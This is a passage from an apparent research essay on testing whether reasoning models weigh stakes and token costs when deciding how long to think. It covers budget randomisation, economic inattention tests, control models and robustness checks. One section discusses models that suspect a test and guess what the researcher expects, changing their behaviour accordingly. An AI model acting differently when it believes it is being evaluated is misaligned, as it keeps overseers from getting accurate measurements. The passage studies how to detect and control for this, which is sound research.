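Schulz and Scheuber also design a devaluation test in which the agent learns through training instead of reading about rewards. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer, since long practice may strengthen habits. The researchers then devalue the reward and test both copies without feedback. An untrained copy reads a description of the training and takes the same test. If it behaves like the trained copies, reading a description is enough to produce the result. The researchers first have to show that the untrained copy can use such a description on another task, or its failure would mean little.

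### Measuring the gain curve

All these predictions depend on how much more thinking would help. Wang, who compared people's and models' right and wrong attempts at the same problems, proposes measuring this by assigning token budgets at random. The aim is to estimate

p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

This is the chance that a given model answers a given problem correctly when the researcher sets its budget to b tokens. Assigning budgets at random matters because a model may write long traces when it is struggling, which makes thinking look harmful even if it helps. Wang suggests repeating each combination of model, problem and budget under the same sampling settings, and using the same procedure to get an answer whenever the budget runs out.

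A thinking budget has to be a hard token cap, not an effort setting. *Entertain, then Cancel* notes that capping the trace changes only the number of thinking tokens, whereas gpt-oss's effort levels also change the system prompt. Researchers also have to measure each model separately, because the best limit can differ between models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on one test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a limit of 1,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter one with 2,000.

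The researcher can use the curve to calculate what each length would have earned. At baseline, stopping at 1,000 tokens earns 60.6 cents on average, 2,000 tokens earn 69.2, and 4,000 earn 58.5. If the stakes double, 2,000 tokens earn 158.3 cents and 4,000 earn 157.1. Compared with stopping at 2,000 tokens, a model that always uses 4,000 loses 10.7 cents per question at baseline but only 1.2 cents when the stakes double. Poor choices are therefore easier to detect when tokens are expensive than when stakes are high.

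A more precise test compares the slope of the accuracy curve at the point where the model stopped thinking. At baseline, a model that weighs costs and benefits would stop when another hundred tokens add about one percentage point of accuracy. That slope should change when the prompt states a new price, but it would stay the same if the model had learned a fixed trade-off in training. A model that stops at a confidence threshold would have the same accuracy at every stopping point, and therefore different slopes on easy and hard problems. If the model follows a rule based on cues, neither the slope nor the accuracy has to follow any pattern.

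Measuring slopes directly would take far too many runs. Near 90% accuracy, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 14,000 runs at each of two budgets. Researchers would instead have to fit a smooth curve to results from widely spaced budgets and check that their conclusions don't depend on the curve's assumed shape.

Cutting finished traces short takes less compute. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces from five open-weight models at every tenth of their length and forced an answer each time. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full one. When they replaced the trace with random tokens of the same length, accuracy stayed close to the no-trace level, so the gain came from the content of the reasoning, not from the amount of text.

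Their curves are not yet the gain curves this design needs. A tenth of a long trace contains more tokens than a tenth of a short one, so the researcher has to convert the cuts into token counts and analyse each problem separately. A cut trace also shows what the model had worked out by that point without being told it would be cut off. The model might have planned differently if it had been given its budget at the start.

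The method used to force an answer can also distort the curve. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had often written a box for its answer at the end of its trace, which biased the forced answer towards option A. Its accuracy therefore fell sharply over the last tenth of its traces, and a researcher who missed the cause might conclude that the model should have stopped earlier.

### A test that needs only the answers

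Some developers hide reasoning traces or don't report their length. Researchers could still use an economic test of costly attention, which needs only the stakes and the accuracy. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, work out which patterns of mistakes are consistent with someone weighing the benefit of information against its cost, without assuming what the cost is.

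Their test has two parts. People have to make the best choice given what they have learned, and it must be impossible to increase the total value of their choices by swapping what they learned between decisions. Suppose a model answers the same questions at two stakes levels, V₁ and V₂, with accuracies p₁ and p₂. Its thinking costs K₁ and K₂, which nobody can observe. If it weighs well, its choice at each level is at least as good as copying its choice at the other:

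V₁p₁ − K₁ ≥ V₁p₂ − K₂

V₂p₂ − K₂ ≥ V₂p₁ − K₁

When we add the two lines, the costs cancel, leaving

(V₁ − V₂)(p₁ − p₂) ≥ 0

The test requires that accuracy not fall when the stakes rise. A model that ignores stakes also passes, because its accuracy is the same at both levels. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, call this kind of two-option experiment "undemanding", and 81% of people in theirs showed no significant violation. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) applies Caplin and Dean's conditions to language-model agents, but an agent that passes them may still ignore stakes.

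*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) adds a stricter condition that holds only if stakes do not affect how much someone learns. In experiments like these, it requires equal accuracy at every stakes level. A model that passes Caplin and Dean's test but fails the stricter one must therefore be responding to stakes in the right direction.

In one of the experiments they reanalysed, people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red, and a correct answer earned them a chance of a cash prize. They were right 67% of the time when that chance was 5%, and 71% of the time when it was 40%. These results pass Caplin and Dean's test but fail the stricter one, because if people's attention had been fixed, they could have been right 71% of the time for the smaller reward too. The failure was statistically significant across all four reward levels. But when people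 judged the size of an angle, there was no strong evidence that rewards affected how much they learned. Extra effort may not have helped, so a model that passes the stricter test isn't necessarily ignoring stakes.

Accuracy is a less sensitive measure than trace length. In the baseline example, doubling the stakes raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, and detecting that change takes about 432 runs per condition, compared with 48 for the change in trace length.

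A different version of the test adds an option. Suppose a model has to choose between payments that depend on whether a mathematical statement is true. It initially assigns a 50% probability to the statement being true, and it can work out the answer for 20 cents.

| Option | Pays if true | Pays if false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| B | 40 cents | 55 cents |
| C | 100 cents | 0 cents |

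With only A and B available, knowing the truth would add 2.5 cents on average, so a weigher should choose A without thinking. Adding C raises that gain to 27.5 cents, so the weigher should work out whether the statement is true and choose B whenever it is false. The weigher therefore chooses B more often when C is available. Dean and Neligh explain that this can't happen if attention is fixed, because a new option can then only draw choices away from the existing ones. They found that people's choices violated this prediction.

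A model could also produce the same result by following a learned rule to think longer when the menu is longer. Replacing C with an option that always pays 30 cents would control for this, because the menu would be just as long but a model that weighs whether thinking is worthwhile would have no reason to think.

### Models that follow a known rule

A negative result means little if the tests would have missed a model that really weighs costs. Researchers can find out by running them on models whose rule they already know. Starting from one reasoning model, they could build four versions:

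- one that trains with many stated stakes and prices, and earns the value of its answer minus the charge for tokens;
- one that stops when a measure of its confidence reaches 90%;
- one that trains with a single penalty per token, whatever the prompt states;
- one that learns to write a set amount for each type of problem, and more when the prompt contains the word "important".

Someone who doesn't know which version is which then runs the tests and tries to identify each version's rule. With several copies of every version, researchers can estimate how often the tests give the wrong answer. If the tests can't detect weighing in a model built to weigh, they can't support the conclusion that an ordinary model doesn't weigh.

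Several existing methods could provide these versions. De Sabbata and colleagues trained models with a fixed penalty, and *When2Think* (2026) trained models to decide whether to think and for how long. Separate software can apply the confidence threshold by monitoring the trace and ending it when the condition is met. Such a rule is exact, but it may be easier to recognise than one a network has learned.

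Training may also fail to produce the intended rule. In Singh's experiments with a clock, one model kept answering on time even though it could have earned more by ignoring the limit. Researchers therefore need to confirm on fresh problems that each version follows its intended rule before using it as a control. The version trained on many prices might also memorise a length for each combination of stakes and price. To check for this, researchers should withhold some prices and problem types from its training.

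Caplin and colleagues describe an earlier use of their tests on an algorithm that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its predictions passed Caplin and Dean's conditions but failed the stricter one, which is also the result for many people. The algorithm gets its incentives from the loss function that training minimises, so a system can pass without weighing anything when it makes a prediction. A test of reasoning models therefore has to change the stakes after training.

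### Models that suspect a test

Prompts about zorbs and token charges don't look like ordinary requests, so a model may treat them as an experiment. If it assumes the payments are imaginary, it may ignore them even though it would weigh real ones. It may also guess what the researcher hopes to see and behave accordingly. Schulz and Scheuber point out that psychologists have long known of this problem with human participants, who can produce a result just because they have worked out what the researcher expects.

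Exam-like wording can also change the length of reasoning by itself. Ahmed and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the same arithmetic problems with an exam-style prompt and a casual one. The exam-style prompt lengthened the reasoning by 363 characters at medium effort and 296 at high effort, and raised accuracy by 2 and 12 percentage points. Exam-style headings in Urdu also lengthened the reasoning, but accuracy at high effort was lower than with the casual English prompt. The exam-style prompts asked for step-by-step working, so the extra length doesn't show that the model suspected a test. Still, a stakes sentence that makes a prompt sound more like an exam could lengthen the reasoning even if the model isn't weighing the stakes.

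Each run should include only one combination of stakes and price, so the prompt doesn't reveal what the researcher is varying. The researcher can also add exam-style wording to half the prompts at every level of stakes. If the wording lengthens all traces by the same proportion, the researcher can still measure the effect of stakes. If stakes matter only in the exam-style prompts, the model may be changing its behavior because the prompt looks like a test.

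It also helps to replace promised payments with consequences the model can observe, such as a shared token budget. An agent doing ordinary work could face different budgets from day to day without being told about an experiment. This is the most natural version of the test but the hardest to control, because the tasks would differ too.

### Whether a good enough rule is weighing

If a model passed every test, a critic might object that it could still be following a very elaborate learned rule that sets a suitable length of thinking for each combination of problem, stakes and cost. A defender could reply that a rule that always gives the right length is weighing, so there is no further difference to find.

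The two descriptions predict different behavior in conditions that training did not cover. Suppose a network has learned the best number of tokens to write at prices from 0.005 to 0.02 cents per token, and treats any higher price as if it were 0.02. At every price it trained on, it would behave the same as a network that weighs. At 0.1 cents, it would write 1,386 tokens and lose an average of 58.6 cents per question, while a network that weighs would guess at once and gain an average of 20 cents.

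Changing the form of the cost is a harder test than changing its size. A model trained only with a price per token could face a charge per second, a shared budget, or a rule that each paragraph of reasoning uses up one of its remaining attempts. If its effort still responds correctly, a memorised list of prices is a poor explanation. Adams and Dickinson's experiment is similarly convincing because the rats pressed the lever less for a food that had made them ill, although nobody had trained them to do so.

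Measuring persistence under one set of conditions cannot show whether a model is weighing its options or following a learned rule. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considered counting how many times a model chose to measure a block before estimating its height, but the researchers acknowledge that this count can't distinguish deliberation from habit. A high count could reflect a strong preference for accuracy, since each extra measurement helps less than the last, but language models can also get stuck repeating the same output. Raising the price of each measurement would help separate the two explanations, because a model stuck in a loop would keep measuring regardless.

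After each success, the critic could propose a broader rule. But a rule that produces the right effort for new prices, new kinds of cost and new problems has to represent what thinking is likely to gain and what it will cost, in whatever form. Following such a rule counts as weighing under a behavioural definition, so the objection fails. The objection remains under the view of Hubinger and colleagues, for whom the internal algorithm matters, and only experiments on the network's internal signals could answer it.

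No set of tests covers every condition, so a claim that a model weighs costs should state the range of conditions tested. The chess players who seemed to reuse familiar thinking times suggest that people's weighing has limits too. Developers seldom publish their training data and rewards, so it is hard to know which conditions are new to a commercial model. Openly trained models are therefore better subjects. When the training is secret, the best substitute is to test the model with an invented currency or an unusual kind of charge.
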